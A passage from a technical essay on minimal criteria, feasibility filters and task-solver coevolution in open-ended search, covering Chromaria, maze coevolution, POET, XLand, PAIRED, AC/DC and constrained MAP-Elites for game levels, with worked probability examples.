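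Whether 87.5% is better than 75% therefore depends on how much one values order. The 75% setting produced more colours and more varied behaviour, and creatures still became better at planting. The experiment tested no settings between 75% and no criterion, so it does not show how far a designer could relax the rule before competence declined.

Even at 87.5%, creatures could pass without using the ground's colours to choose where to plant. As the ground became more complicated, its colours became harder to use as signals. Some creatures still turned in response to them, but others ignored them, moved in a smooth arc and planted once their compass showed a certain direction. The check was accurate, because these creatures' colours did match the ground. But if the intended property was reading the ground and choosing a suitable place, they lacked it. Soros and colleagues treat the compass as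 a more reliable guide than the ground's colours, not as a loophole.

They expect the balance between strict and loose rules to matter in other artificial worlds too, including those with no explicit criterion, such as Avida. They also imagine an early Earth where only organisms more capable than a single cell could reproduce. That rule would have eliminated the building blocks of later life. These comparisons make the general lesson plausible, but the percentages apply only to one world, one seed creature and one rule about colour. POET's criterion, by contrast, depends on what its current walkers can do, so its strictness changes as they improve.

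Chromaria's criterion required an ability, which decayed when the researchers removed the criterion. A safety rule instead forbids something, and a search without one might become more dangerous while remaining competent. Relaxing the two kinds of rule also has different effects. The extra creatures that planted at 75% did no harm by matching the ground less closely, and they gave later creatures new colours to plant on. Relaxing a harm filter would let in some harmful candidates, and a designer could not decide how many to accept by measuring diversity.

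## Mazes, terrains and games: keeping tasks that are neither impossible nor trivial

In Chromaria, the designers fixed how closely a creature had to match the ground, and earlier creatures determined which colours the ground offered. Other systems evolve tasks and solvers together, so each population tests the other. The designer then doesn't have to specify how hard a task should be, because that depends on what the current solvers can do.

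Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved mazes together with neural networks that navigate them. A solver may reproduce if it solves at least one maze in the current population, and a maze may reproduce if at least one current solver solves it, regardless of speed or novelty.

Suppose a solver gets through a maze with three walls. The system makes a slightly altered copy of the solver, runs it on the current mazes, and keeps the copy if it gets through at least one. It also copies the maze, adds a fourth wall, and keeps the new maze only if a current solver gets through it. When a population is full, the system removes its oldest members to make room. The four-wall maze can then have offspring with five walls, and the solver that got through it can have offspring that get through the five-wall mazes. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful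 paths through them, without an archive of past behaviours or a measure of how much behaviours differed.

Wang and colleagues point out that this method puts no pressure on a solver to improve once it has solved a maze. Complexity can increase only by drift, when a mutation happens to produce a harder maze that some solver can already handle. The rule treats the four-wall maze and the three-wall maze as equally good.

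### A cap on the solvers that use each maze

This indifference favours easy mazes. Suppose that 90% of the altered copies of solvers on an easy maze can still solve it, but only 60% of those on a hard maze can. If the two lineages otherwise reproduce at the same rate, the first grows 1.5 times as fast per generation, and after ten generations it outnumbers the second by 58 to 1. Something similar happens to the mazes, because a mutation that opens a shortcut is unlikely to leave a maze without solvers, whereas one that closes a passage may.

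*Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarizes a workshop at which Kenneth Stanley described a remedy. He capped the number of solvers that could qualify to reproduce by solving any one maze. If the cap is five, for example, a sixth solver can't qualify through the easiest maze and has to solve another, so filling a population of 100 requires solutions to at least 20 different mazes. Stanley compared this to foraging animals, which are more likely to specialize in one food if it is very abundant than if there are several scarcer ones.

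With the cap, solvers could not all converge on the easiest maze, mazes could not all become easy, and the search produced more diverse and difficult mazes. The cap also preserved diversity without comparing genomes. The workshop summary gives the direction of these changes but not their size.

Because the cap applies to each maze rather than each kind of maze, twenty near-copies of an easy maze would offer 100 places in total. The rule as Stanley described it would therefore not by itself stop a population from filling up with them. It would work best if mutations changed mazes enough that a solver for one often failed on the next.

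An older technique, resource sharing, achieves something similar with a score. *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata* describes a version in which solvers earn more for problems that few others can solve. If a problem's solvers split one point equally, each would get 0.02 points when there were 50 solvers and 0.5 when there were two. The cap keeps a yes-or-no rule instead of a score, but it treats the first solver of a maze the same as the fifth.

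Someone at the workshop objected that a well-designed evolutionary system should become diverse without a mechanism to enforce it. Stanley largely agreed, but replied that caps and minimal criteria help diversity emerge without rewarding it directly. Another participant worried that the search might still converge in the long run. Stanley conceded that existing simulations limit what can evolve, since a system that evolves mazes can only produce more varied mazes.

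### POET's order of tests

POET filters out courses on which a walker scores below 50 or above 300, leaving those the walker seems likely to learn. This is one of several tests, and their order affects which courses survive.

A course may have offspring only if its walker scores at least 200, which usually means reaching the end. Each new course starts with a copy of its parent's walker. POET runs this copy on the course and discards the course if the score falls outside the window. It then ranks the remaining courses by novelty, calculated as in novelty search but from the courses' parameters instead of behaviour. Taking the courses in that order, it tests the walkers from all the active courses on each one, both as they are and after one step of training on the new course, and gives the course the best of them. It then applies the window again, because the course may be trivial for its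 new walker.

The pseudocode gives this procedure, which ranks courses by novelty, but the paper's description of the experiment gives priority to the lowest-scoring courses. The two rules could select quite different courses. Ranking by novelty favours unusual combinations of obstacles, whether hard or fairly easy, while the lowest-scoring courses are the most likely to be impossible.

Because of the order of the tests, POET can also discard courses that one of its walkers could already handle. If the parent's walker scores 40, POET discards the course before the second check, so no other walker tries it, even if one of them would have scored 200.

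Filtering first presumably saves computation. One training step takes 512 trial runs. With ten active courses, trying all the walkers on one new course would take ten training steps and 20 further runs, or 5,140 runs. A full batch of 512 new courses would take about 2.6 million runs, whereas the first filter needs roughly one run per course.

The lower limit is also much stricter for walkers that fall than for walkers that stop. A fall subtracts 100 points and ends the run, so a walker that falls must already have earned 150 points to reach 50, while one that stops in front of an obstacle needs only 50. Since 200 points usually mean reaching the end, the first walker has to get roughly three quarters of the way and the second only a quarter. The window therefore favours courses on which walkers stop at an obstacle over courses on which they try it and fall, although an attempt may be the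 better sign that a walker is about to learn.

Mutation changes the limits on gap width by only 0.4 at a time and those on stump height by only 0.2. After a gap or stump first appears in a lineage, its upper limit needs at least 23 more increases to reach the maximum. These small steps make a new course more likely to fall inside the window, but they mean the search has to keep a lineage going for a long time to reach the hardest courses.

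### XLand: comparison with a control

DeepMind's XLand (2021), a predecessor of the simulated world in which AdA trained, combines a landscape, a set of goals and sometimes other players into a task. Its filter compares the agent in training with a control policy, a second way of acting that serves as a baseline. It accepts a task only if three conditions hold:

- the agent has a low probability of scoring highly;
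- the agent has a high probability of doing better than the control by some margin;
- the control scores poorly.

The first condition removes tasks that the agent has mastered, and the second removes those on which it makes no progress. An impossible task fails the second condition because the agent and the control both score nothing. The third removes tasks that need little skill. POET has no equivalent of the third condition, so it would accept a course on which almost any movement earned 100 points. XLand's thresholds also change during training, whereas POET's limits of 50 and 300 points stay fixed.

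Comparing the agent with a control gives some protection against luck. Suppose a task is a pure lottery that each wins with probability p. The agent wins while the control loses with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. If the filter compared single attempts, requiring the agent to come out ahead more than 25% of the time would exclude every such lottery, while a lower threshold would let some through.

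XLand's filter also discards tasks that are too hard for the agent now, but this does less harm than in the maze system. XLand draws candidate tasks from a procedural generator, so it can draw a similar task later, when the agent is better. When the evolutionary maze system deletes a maze, it also loses any mazes that would have evolved from it.

### PAIRED: rewarding the gap between two agents

These filters wait for a suitable task to appear. Another approach is to train the generator to make one. If its reward is simply the agent's failure, it can succeed by producing impossible tasks. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead rewards a task-maker for regret, meaning how much worse an agent does on a task than the best possible policy would. For a task θ, let V*(θ) be the average score of the best possible policy and V_P(θ) that of the agent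 in training. Then

regret(θ) = V*(θ) − V_P(θ).

The task-maker's reward is the difference between the best policy's score and the agent's. Both score zero on an impossible maze and both score the same on a trivial one, so the task-maker gets no reward for either. It gets the most reward for a maze that the best policy solves and the agent doesn't. If quick solutions score higher than slow ones, it also gets more reward for the easiest maze that the agent fails than for a long and complicated one.

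PAIRED works more like a penalty than a hard constraint. The task-maker can still produce an impossible maze, and the agent can still waste time on it, but the task-maker has an incentive to stop.

The best possible policy is usually unknown, so PAIRED trains a second agent to take its place. The task-maker and this second agent both gain when the second agent beats the first. If V_A(θ) is the second agent's average score, the estimate is

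V_A(θ) − V_P(θ) = regret(θ) − [V*(θ) − V_A(θ)].

The estimate is too low by the amount that the second agent's return falls short of the best policy's. If a maze has a solution that neither agent can find, the true regret may be large, but the estimate is zero, the same as for a maze with no solution. PAIRED therefore can't distinguish impossible mazes from those that are only too hard for both agents, unless the second agent learns faster than the first. If the first agent does better on a maze, the estimate is negative.

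Luck can make the estimate too high. In practice, PAIRED compares the second agent's best attempt with the first agent's average. Suppose that a task is a lottery that anyone wins with probability p, and that each agent has ten attempts. No policy can do better than p, so the true regret is zero. But the second agent wins at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, so the expected estimate is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − p.

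For p = 10%, this is 0.55 out of a maximum possible regret of 1, and it peaks at about 0.70 when p is 23%. The task-maker can therefore get a high reward for a task that teaches nothing. Comparing the two agents' average results would remove this bias, but would also give less credit for a rare success that reflects real skill.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if the players reach a suitable equilibrium, the first agent's policy minimizes its worst-case regret over all tasks. The proof doesn't show that training will reach this equilibrium. While the agents are still learning, the task-maker responds to the estimated regret.

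### Measuring the success rate directly

Later methods dropped the second agent and inferred regret from one agent's own results, for instance by comparing its best score on a level with its current average. In 2024, Alexander Rutherford, Michael Beukman and colleagues found that the scores in use did a poor job of identifying levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. They proposed measuring this directly. They ran the agent several times on each of many random levels, calculated its success rate p, and trained on the levels with the highest values of

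p(1 − p).

The agent's success rate multiplied by its failure rate gives a score that is zero for levels it never or always solves and highest, at 0.25, for those it solves half the time. At success rates of 10% and 90%, the score is 0.09. In several environments where each attempt either succeeds or fails, choosing levels by this score beat both choosing them at random and methods based on estimated regret. Some language models that write their own training tasks receive rewards based on similar measures of success rate.

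The measure is easier to check than regret because it does not require knowing the best policy, but the decision still depends on the number of attempts. A level that the agent solves 5% of the time has a 60% chance of producing no successes in ten attempts, and would then look impossible. The measure also gives its highest possible value to a coin toss, which has a success rate of 50% but depends only on chance. XLand's comparison with a control would help exclude such tasks, since the control would do equally well on them.

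### AC/DC: language models and tasks that evolve together

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its system, AC/DC, starts with at least three models fine-tuned from the same base. It produces new models by merging, which combines the changes that fine-tuning made to two parent models, and then adding some noise. A separate, larger language model, the "scientist", writes tasks, each with a question, an answer and code to score responses.

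When AC/DC alters a task, it first checks how many of the current models solve it, then uses this pass rate to decide whether to ask the scientist for a harder task, an easier one or a new variant. A judge model compares the result with the three most similar existing tasks and rejects it if it isn't new enough. The scientist then tries to solve its own task, and the system runs the scoring code so that the scientist can repair errors. Finally, AC/DC applies the maze rule by removing any task that no model in the population solves, but improves on it by restoring the parent task so that the lineage continues.

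AC/DC also screens new models with a "gibberish filter", which discards those that merging has broken. A judge model assesses whether each new model's answers to three random tasks are coherent. If one incoherent answer is enough for rejection, a model that produces gibberish half the time has a 12.5% chance of passing, and one that does so 10% of the time has a 73% chance.

AC/DC needs to filter out broken models because it selects for diversity as well as performance. It always keeps the best model, and scores each of the others by how much its record of solved and unsolved tasks differs from those of the most similar better models. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the distance between two models is the number of tasks on which their records differ. Model A solves tasks 1 to 9, model B solves tasks 1 to 7 and task 10, and model C solves nothing. B differs from A on three tasks. C differs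 from A on nine and from B on eight, an average of 8.5, so it ranks above B because it fails at everything. A hard constraint on coherence prevents this, at least for models that fail because they produce gibberish.

Dai and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and measured coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a selected group answers correctly. The losses below are in percentage points.

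| What they removed | Loss with 3 models | Loss with 8 models |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish filter | 2.46 | 1.18 |
| Selection for quality and diversity | 2.39 | 0.88 |
| Other single parts, such as mutation or the novelty filter | 0.50 to 1.16 | 0.37 to 1.19 |
| All the evolutionary parts at once | 2.36 | 7.02 |

With three models, removing the gibberish filter hurt more than removing any other single part, but with eight, it hurt no more than removing the most useful of the others. Removing everything hurt slightly less than removing the gibberish filter alone in groups of three, so small differences in this table are weak evidence. The 7-point loss with eight models is much clearer. The paper's main text has no separate figure for the filter that removes unsolved tasks. In a related test with eight models, evolving tasks alongside the models gave 3.62 points more coverage than evolving the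 models on a fixed set of tasks, but that gain comes from the whole process of making and selecting tasks.

Three expert reviewers also checked a sample of 47 generated tasks and rated 97.8% of them correct and 68.9% different from standard benchmarks. This is encouraging, although the sample is small. If one task in ten were wrong, a sample of this size would contain at most one wrong task about 5% of the time.

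Coverage has the same weakness as the task filter, because it gives full credit if any model in the group is right. If a question has four options, eight independent guesses include the right one 90% of the time, so a fair comparison gives a single model eight attempts too. Across four families of models, AC/DC's groups of eight covered on average 2.04 points more than one ordinary model answering eight times, with results ranging from 1.04 points worse to 7.04 better. The groups also covered 2.99 points more than a single answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but when the system had to choose one of its eight answers, it did 7.17 points worse than GPT-4o.

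During evolution, AC/DC also limited answers to 512 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, so a valid task that needed a longer answer would look impossible. Dai and colleagues suggest that the limit favoured concise models, which then did better on benchmarks with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

### Tasks that are too hard for now

Discarding tasks that are too hard for the current solvers loses less when the search can generate those tasks again later. POET changes its courses in fixed steps, so as long as the parent course is still active, it can produce much the same child again after the walkers have improved. A scientist model writing tasks in English is less likely to produce the same task twice. AC/DC restores the parent task, which allows another attempt from the same starting point but does not preserve the scientist's idea for the discarded task.

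A builder could store the rejected tasks and test them again later, but this would use computing time on impossible tasks. Their share of the store would also grow, because the builder would remove the possible ones as solvers learned them. For mazes, builders could run a path-finding program, delete the impossible mazes and store only the hard ones. No such program exists for most walking courses or written questions.

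### Tasks solved by accident

"Solved by at least one" also becomes a weaker test as the population grows. If each of N solvers independently passes a task with probability f, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

| Each solver's chance of passing | 10 solvers | 100 solvers | 1,000 solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost certain |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost certain |

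The calculation is the same whether solvers pass because they have a little skill or because they are lucky. A larger population therefore keeps more hard but valid tasks, and also more broken tasks that someone passes by chance, such as a question whose wrong answer key matches a model's mistake. Requiring several solvers to pass instead of one removes both kinds.

It helps more to run the successful solver again under different conditions, since repeated success is less likely to be luck. POET stores the random seed of each course so that it can reproduce the terrain exactly, but a walker whose stride happens to suit one arrangement of stumps may cross it every time. A new seed would place different stumps within the same limits and show whether the walker can handle that type of course.

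Selection also has little effect when creatures can meet its criterion by luck. Kachler and Miras (2023), in *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots*, simulated 30 robots in ten runs. A predator reproduced by catching prey. A prey robot reproduced if it was the nearest one within a set distance when a predator died of hunger. Two thirds of new robots were meant to inherit a mutated copy of a parent's controller, and the rest received a random one. If inheritance made no difference, about 66% of successful predators should have had inherited controllers, but 72.5% did. Among the prey that predators caught, 65% had inherited controllers, so inheritance hardly helped prey escape.

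Kachler and Miras suggest that the criteria explain the difference. Catching prey requires the behaviour they wanted predators to evolve, whereas a prey robot may be near a dying predator for many reasons. The experiment did not isolate this cause, because the two species also had to learn different things. But the explanation is consistent with the maze case, where a solver that gets through one maze by luck is as eligible to reproduce as one that can navigate.

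Repeated tests don't help when a solver exploits an error in the simulator or a gap in the rules, because the exploit works every time. David Ha let a search redesign a simulated walker's body as well as its controller. Without limits on the design, the search produced an extremely tall robot that fell over and landed near the exit. POET's walkers can't do this because their bodies are fixed.

In a system where tasks and solvers qualify each other to reproduce, an exploit could spread through both populations. Suppose that an error in the simulator lets a solver pass through walls that meet at a certain angle. A maze with such a corner but no real path can now be solved, so both the maze and its solver qualify to reproduce. Their offspring will often inherit the corner and the trick. A cap on the number of solvers per maze would slow the spread through any one maze, but it would send surplus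 solvers to other mazes with the same fault. Every survivor would meet the criterion, and the mazes might even become more elaborate, since walls that don't stop the solvers can accumulate freely. The path-finding program would immediately detect that a maze has no real path, because it does not use the faulty simulation.

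## Evolved game content: what is lost when infeasible candidates are discarded

When minimal criterion coevolution deletes a maze, it also loses all the maze's possible descendants. A builder could instead keep infeasible candidates for breeding and release only feasible ones. Researchers who evolve video game levels have compared the two policies. Their hard constraint is usually playability. For example, players on a strategy map must be able to reach each other.

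They also want many different levels, so several of them use MAP-Elites, the quality diversity algorithm that found ways around the robot arm's disabled gripper. The designer chooses a few features, such as a level's number of walls and its symmetry, and divides the range of each into intervals, which produces a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with those features. The algorithm picks an occupied cell at random and mutates a copy of its candidate. It then measures the copy's quality and its features, which determine its cell. The copy takes that cell if the cell is empty or its current candidate scores lower.

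With ten intervals for walls and ten for symmetry, the grid has 100 cells. A mediocre level with an unusual layout survives because it competes only with levels in the same cell. *DéjàQ* (2026) applies the method outside games to evolve training questions for a language model, using categories instead of numerical intervals.

This procedure does not enforce any hard constraint. The simplest way to add one is to discard every infeasible copy before it enters the grid. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius call the equivalent rule in other evolutionary algorithms a "death penalty" in *Constrained Novelty Search*. They cite an old objection that the search loses all the useful genetic material that infeasible candidates contain.

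### Playable levels that only broken levels lead to

Suppose a level consists of one pit, which the player has to cross. The player can jump two tiles unaided. A springboard at the edge carries the player over a pit of four or five tiles, but if the pit is any narrower, the player lands on spikes beyond it. A mutation either changes the pit's width by one tile or adds or removes the springboard.

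| | 1 tile | 2 tiles | 3 tiles | 4 tiles | 5 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No springboard | playable | playable | too wide | too wide | too wide |
| Springboard | spikes | spikes | spikes | playable | playable |

The search starts at the top left and soon finds the two-tile pit. From there, widening the pit makes it too wide to jump, and adding a springboard throws the player onto the spikes. If the search discards both of these levels, it will never reach the two playable levels at the bottom right. If it keeps the three-tile pit, it can add a springboard, which gives another unplayable level, and then widen the pit once more to get a playable one.

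A larger mutation could skip the broken levels. With three kinds of change to choose from, a mutation that made three random changes at once would turn a two-tile pit into a four-tile pit with a springboard one time in nine. But a real level allows far more kinds of change. If there were 100 and the new level required three particular ones, a mutation would succeed about once in 167,000 attempts. A search that kept the broken levels, and always bred from the right one, would need about 183 attempts on average, because it could make the changes one at a time.

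*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) lists gaps in the range of achievable features among the conditions that limit how well the MAP-Elites grid can search. A playability rule can create such gaps, as it does here.

### Breeding feasible and infeasible candidates separately

Steven Kimbrough and colleagues published a way to keep infeasible candidates in 2008. Their feasible-infeasible two-population algorithm, FI-2Pop, works as follows:

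1. Check every candidate and place it in either the feasible or the infeasible population.
2. Choose parents in the feasible population by quality, and parents in the infeasible population by how close they are to meeting the constraints.
3. Let candidates breed only within their own population.
4. Check the offspring and place each one according to its own status, whatever its parents' status was.
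5. Repeat, and at the end return the best feasible candidate.

In the pit example, closeness to feasibility could be the number of tiles by which the player falls short or overshoots. A three-tile pit is off by one tile, with or without a springboard, while a two-tile pit with a springboard is off by two. Selection in the infeasible population would therefore favour three-tile pits. The two versions of that pit, with and without a springboard, are the two infeasible levels on the shortest route that stays closest to feasibility.

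The two groups never compete, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much quality makes up for a violation, which a penalty would require. The method also searches near the border between feasible and infeasible designs, where the best design often lies. Liapis and colleagues give the example of a cheap engineering part whose risk of failure is close to the safety limit.

Selecting infeasible candidates by their closeness to feasibility works poorly when the infeasible region is wide. Candidates in the middle of the region are the furthest from feasibility, so selection favours those near the edges, including the edge where the search entered. One remedy is to select infeasible candidates for novelty, which spreads them out.

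### Strategy maps with blocked paths

Liapis and colleagues tested both versions on sketches of strategy game maps. Each tile is open ground, an obstacle, a player's base or a resource. The hard constraint required a path from every base to every other base and every resource. A separate repair step kept the numbers of bases and resources within limits.

The distance of a map from feasibility is

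u_b / [B(B − 1)] + u_r / (RB),

where B and R are the numbers of bases and resources, u_b is the number of blocked paths between bases, and u_r is the number between bases and resources. Suppose that a map has two connected bases and four resources, and obstacles cut off two of the resources from both bases. Then u_r is 4 and the distance is 4/8 = 0.5. Opening a way to one of the two resources reduces it to 0.25. The map is still unplayable, but selection can tell that it has improved.

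All four methods in the experiment used novelty search. The first ignored the constraint. The second gave infeasible maps a score of zero, which is the minimal criterion method that Lehman and Stanley introduced. The other two kept a population of infeasible maps. One selected these maps for closeness to feasibility, and the other selected them for novelty.

The team used three map sizes. Of a million random maps, about 30,000 were playable at the small size (8 × 8 tiles), 852 at the medium size and 10 at the large size (16 × 16). Each method ran 50 times for 100 generations with a total population of 100. The team tested each method both with crossover, which made offspring by combining parts of two parent maps, with a 1% chance of mutation, and with mutation alone, which altered 5% to 20% of a single parent's tiles.

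The table shows the average share of tiles on which two playable maps in the final population differed.

| Map size and operator | No constraint | Discard infeasible maps | Keep them, select for closeness | Keep them, select for novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, crossover | 52% | 40% | 47% | 52% |
| Medium, crossover | 19% | 30% | 42% | 48% |
| Large, crossover | 0% | 18% | 36% | 29% |
| Small, mutation | 60% | 58% | 60% | 61% |
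| Medium, mutation | 39% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Large, mutation | 0% | 54% | 54% | 52% |

With crossover, both methods that kept infeasible maps found more varied playable maps than discarding did, at every size. On large maps, the version that selected for closeness found a playable map in all 50 runs, after 8.5 generations on average. Selecting for novelty succeeded in 30 runs. Discarding succeeded in only 7, because it searches at random until it finds a playable map. The 18% in the table must come from those seven runs alone. Novelty search without a constraint sometimes found a playable map and then lost it, because it did not select for playability.

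When the search kept infeasible maps, they took up about half of the population. On medium maps with crossover, the final populations contained about 50 playable maps, compared with 95 when the search discarded infeasible ones.

### What discarding cost in this experiment

Some of the benefit of keeping unplayable maps came from finding the first playable map sooner. To remove that advantage, Liapis and colleagues placed one playable map in the starting population. On large maps with crossover, discarding unplayable maps still produced less diversity, at 27%, than selecting them for closeness to being playable (36%) or for novelty (43%).

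Discarding unplayable maps probably didn't cut off a region of the search space, unlike in the pit example, because a rule about paths doesn't strictly divide these maps. Removing an obstacle never blocks a path, so a lineage could remove all the obstacles from a playable map, move the bases and resources around in the open, and then add the obstacles of any other playable map with the same numbers of bases and resources. Every map along the way would be playable.

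The settings suggest a different explanation. If one map in the starting population is playable and the other 99 score zero, only the playable map can become a parent. Crossing it with itself produces copies, so with a 1% chance of mutation, about 99 of the next 100 maps are identical, and crossover has almost no variation to work with. The two-population methods keep the other 99 maps and continue recombining them, and some of the offspring are playable. Starting from 100 different playable maps raised the diversity of the discarding method from 27% to 32%, which is consistent with this explanation.

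It also fits the results for mutation, which doesn't depend on variety among the parents. With mutation, the three methods that enforced the constraint differed by at most three percentage points at any map size. When mutation started from one playable map, discarding did slightly better on large maps (49%) than the other two methods (47% each).

The second population also helped little when the total population was small. With 20 or 50 maps, selecting for closeness produced significantly more diversity than discarding in 1 of 12 comparisons, and selecting for novelty did so in 3 of 12. Across all 42 comparisons, each method did so in 28. Dividing 20 maps between two populations may leave too few in either for selection to be effective.

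Both two-population methods benefited from an added rule that gave feasible parents at least half of all offspring. Without it, on large maps with mutation, selecting infeasible maps for closeness to feasibility reached a diversity of 41% and selecting them for novelty reached only 10%, while discarding them reached 54%. With novelty selection, the final population contained about one playable map. A builder who keeps infeasible candidates therefore also has to limit their share of the search.

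The path check is exact, so no map with a blocked path can pass it. But a map with every resource beside one player's base can still pass, although it would be unfair to play. The diversity measure compares tiles, but moving a whole map one column to the right changes many tiles and hardly affects how it plays. Liapis and colleagues warn that this measure may favour mutation, which scores well by altering tiles even when it damages the map, and they call for tests with other measures.

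### Infeasible candidates in the MAP-Elites grid

*Talakat* (Khalifa, Lee and colleagues, 2018) combined FI-2Pop with MAP-Elites to generate levels for "bullet hell" games, in which the player dodges many projectiles. Each level is a short script that defines spawners, invisible objects that produce bullets or more spawners. Spawners can therefore multiply out of control. In a first trial with ordinary MAP-Elites, some scripts created millions of spawners in a fraction of a second, which made the search too slow to explore in a reasonable time.

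In the revised algorithm, each cell of the grid holds two populations, one of feasible levels and one of infeasible levels, instead of one candidate. A level is feasible if its number of spawners stays under a maximum and at least ten bullets are on the screen in more than half of the frames. Feasible levels compete on how long a game-playing program survives them. Infeasible levels compete on this survival time multiplied by the share of frames that contain bullets. A mutated level can move to a different cell, the other population, or both.

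Each cell has room for 50 levels, and when it overflows, the algorithm removes infeasible levels first. Near misses therefore remain only in cells with few playable levels, where they help the search most.

The score for infeasible levels doesn't count spawners, so it can guide an overloaded level back to feasibility only indirectly, for instance if the overload cuts the run short. The team ran the new algorithm for 24 hours with each of nine versions of the playing program and found survivable levels of varying difficulty, but reported no figures for the original algorithm for comparison.

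The bullet rule also checks less than a designer would want. Ten bullets in a far corner satisfy it just as ten around the player would. One of the grid's three features measured, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much of the area around the player contained bullets. Survivable levels that scored 3 were much rarer than those that scored 1.

A later design, FI-MAP-Elites, uses two complete grids, one for feasible candidates and one for infeasible ones, and takes parents from each in turn. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2023) builds on it to generate apartment floor plans. A plan must satisfy seven constraints, including that each room is in one piece and that interior passages are at least half a metre wide. The search scores infeasible plans by how many constraints they meet and how close they come to meeting the others.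 The user sees only feasible plans, but the search breeds from both grids.

When infeasible candidates share a single population and are selected for closeness to feasibility, the closest ones can crowd out all the others. The second grid reduces this problem because each cell keeps its own closest candidate, so a floor plan with an unusual shape survives even if it breaks more rules than a conventional one.

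An infeasible grid can also be informative in itself. *A General Purpose Expressive Algorithm for Room Based Environments* proposes mapping both the feasible and infeasible parts of the space to give the designer a broad understanding of the problem. If a region contains no feasible plans, but has near misses that all break the same rule, the designer might relax that rule.

### Using the violations as the grid

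Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019), in *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, took this idea further by using the constraints as the features of the grid. They divided each constraint into five intervals, from no violation to a violation greater than 1. The finished grid shows the best score at each level of violation, so an engineer can see how much relaxing a constraint slightly would improve performance.

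They tested this on 18 standard mathematical problems, each with 10 and with 30 variables, and ran every combination 25 times. With 10 variables and the first of their three settings, MAP-Elites found a feasible solution in every run on five problems, in some runs on another five, and in no run on the remaining eight. It did well on problems that only required a quantity to stay below a limit, and badly on most of those that required an exact value. A specialized algorithm, εDEag, had found feasible solutions to all 18 in every run. On all but one of the problems where MAP-Elites always found a feasible solution, its scores were several orders of magnitude worse than εDEag's.

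Part of the reason may be that the search devoted little time to feasible candidates. One of the problems has four constraints, two limits and two exact values, so its grid has 5⁴ = 625 cells. Four of these cells count as feasible, because the benchmark allows a small error in the exact values. If the grid is full and the algorithm picks parents at random, fewer than 1% of the parents are feasible. Fioravanzo and Iacca suggest a similar explanation, and cite earlier work in which searches that treated violations as additional goals used too many evaluations on infeasible solutions. Liapis and colleagues, by contrast, reserved half of the offspring for feasible parents.

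The result provides little evidence about whether infeasible candidates help a search for diversity. When the only features are violations, the candidates in the grid differ almost entirely in how they break the rules, and a problem with two constraints has only one cell for feasible solutions. The mutations in these tests also used no information about the constraints, whereas εDEag used gradients, which indicate the direction in which a violation shrinks.

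### Comparisons from 2025

Recent studies suggest that the value of infeasible candidates depends heavily on how rare feasible ones are. *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (2025) tested the same kinds of search on a range of games. In three of them, an evolutionary search always ended with an entirely feasible population, so a rule that discarded infeasible candidates would have had little left to discard. For Super Mario Bros, no method produced a single feasible level in 200 generations. A pass-or-fail rule would have been useless there, but the graded quality measure that the searches followed wasn't enough either. The paper suggests that the mutations, the constraints or the size of the levels may be responsible.

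Yiu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Markovian Framing of WaveFunctionCollapse for Procedurally Generating Aesthetically Complex Environments*, tested FI-2Pop on maps whose neighbouring tiles must fit together so that, for example, a path doesn't end abruptly at the water. They also tried subtracting the number of mismatches from each map's score. Both methods did noticeably worse than a third, in which evolution chose the tiles but a constraint solver ruled out any that wouldn't fit, so every finished map obeyed the rules. Even the third method succeeded inconsistently on the hardest targets.

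Rules of this kind are very hard to satisfy by chance. A map of 10 × 10 tiles has 180 pairs of neighbours. If each pair fitted half the time, independently of the others, about one random map in 10⁵⁴ would be feasible. A two-population search then has to spend its early generations repairing tiles, and has no feasible maps to improve until it produces one. The population size of 48 may also have put FI-2Pop at a disadvantage, since it left 24 candidates in each of the two populations, and Liapis and colleagues had found that the method performs worse with small populations.

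*Diverse Level Generation via Machine Learning of Quality Diversity* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2025) avoids the difficulty. It returns to the strategy maps to produce training data for a generative model. Every search started with playable maps, used only mutation, and used the smallest map size, partly because its constraints are easier to satisfy. In the earlier experiment, the method that discarded infeasible maps achieved almost as much diversity under these conditions (54.8%) as the two methods that kept them (55.4% and 55.8%).

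### Breeding from candidates that nobody may release

A two-population search applies the hard constraint to what it releases, but still creates, stores and breeds from candidates that violate it. A strategy map with a blocked path does no harm beyond the computing time it uses, though that can be a serious problem, as the runaway spawners in Talakat showed. The papers on these methods cover games, buildings and mathematical test problems and do not discuss dangerous candidates, so what follows is an inference from how the methods work.

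If running a candidate is dangerous, the risk depends largely on how the search measures closeness to feasibility. Liapis and colleagues could calculate it from the map without anyone playing. A search for robot controllers would usually have to run each one to see how badly it breaks a rule against hitting people, and keeping a second population of infeasible candidates would mean running more controllers that break the rule. Running them in a simulator would be safe if the simulator is accurate enough to judge the violation and the controller can't affect anything outside it.

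A simulator doesn't help if creating the candidate is the hazard. A search for computer programs that keeps its infeasible candidates could accumulate working malware, and an infeasible grid would keep the best example of each kind. The filter would still block the malware's release, but anyone with access to the archive could take it. For such candidates, losing some stepping stones may be acceptable if it avoids having the archive at all.

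Selecting infeasible candidates for closeness to feasibility also makes the check more likely to pass some by mistake. FI-2Pop gives the search a graded score to follow, as the digit network's confidence did, instead of a pass-or-fail result. It also concentrates candidates near the threshold, where measurement errors matter most. Suppose a part must hold 100 kg and the test has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 5 kg. A part that can hold only 85 kg passes about once in 700 tests, while one that can hold 97 kg passes more than a quarter of the time. Breeding infeasible parts towards the threshold replaces the first kind with the second, so the leak rate rises even though the test is just as accurate.

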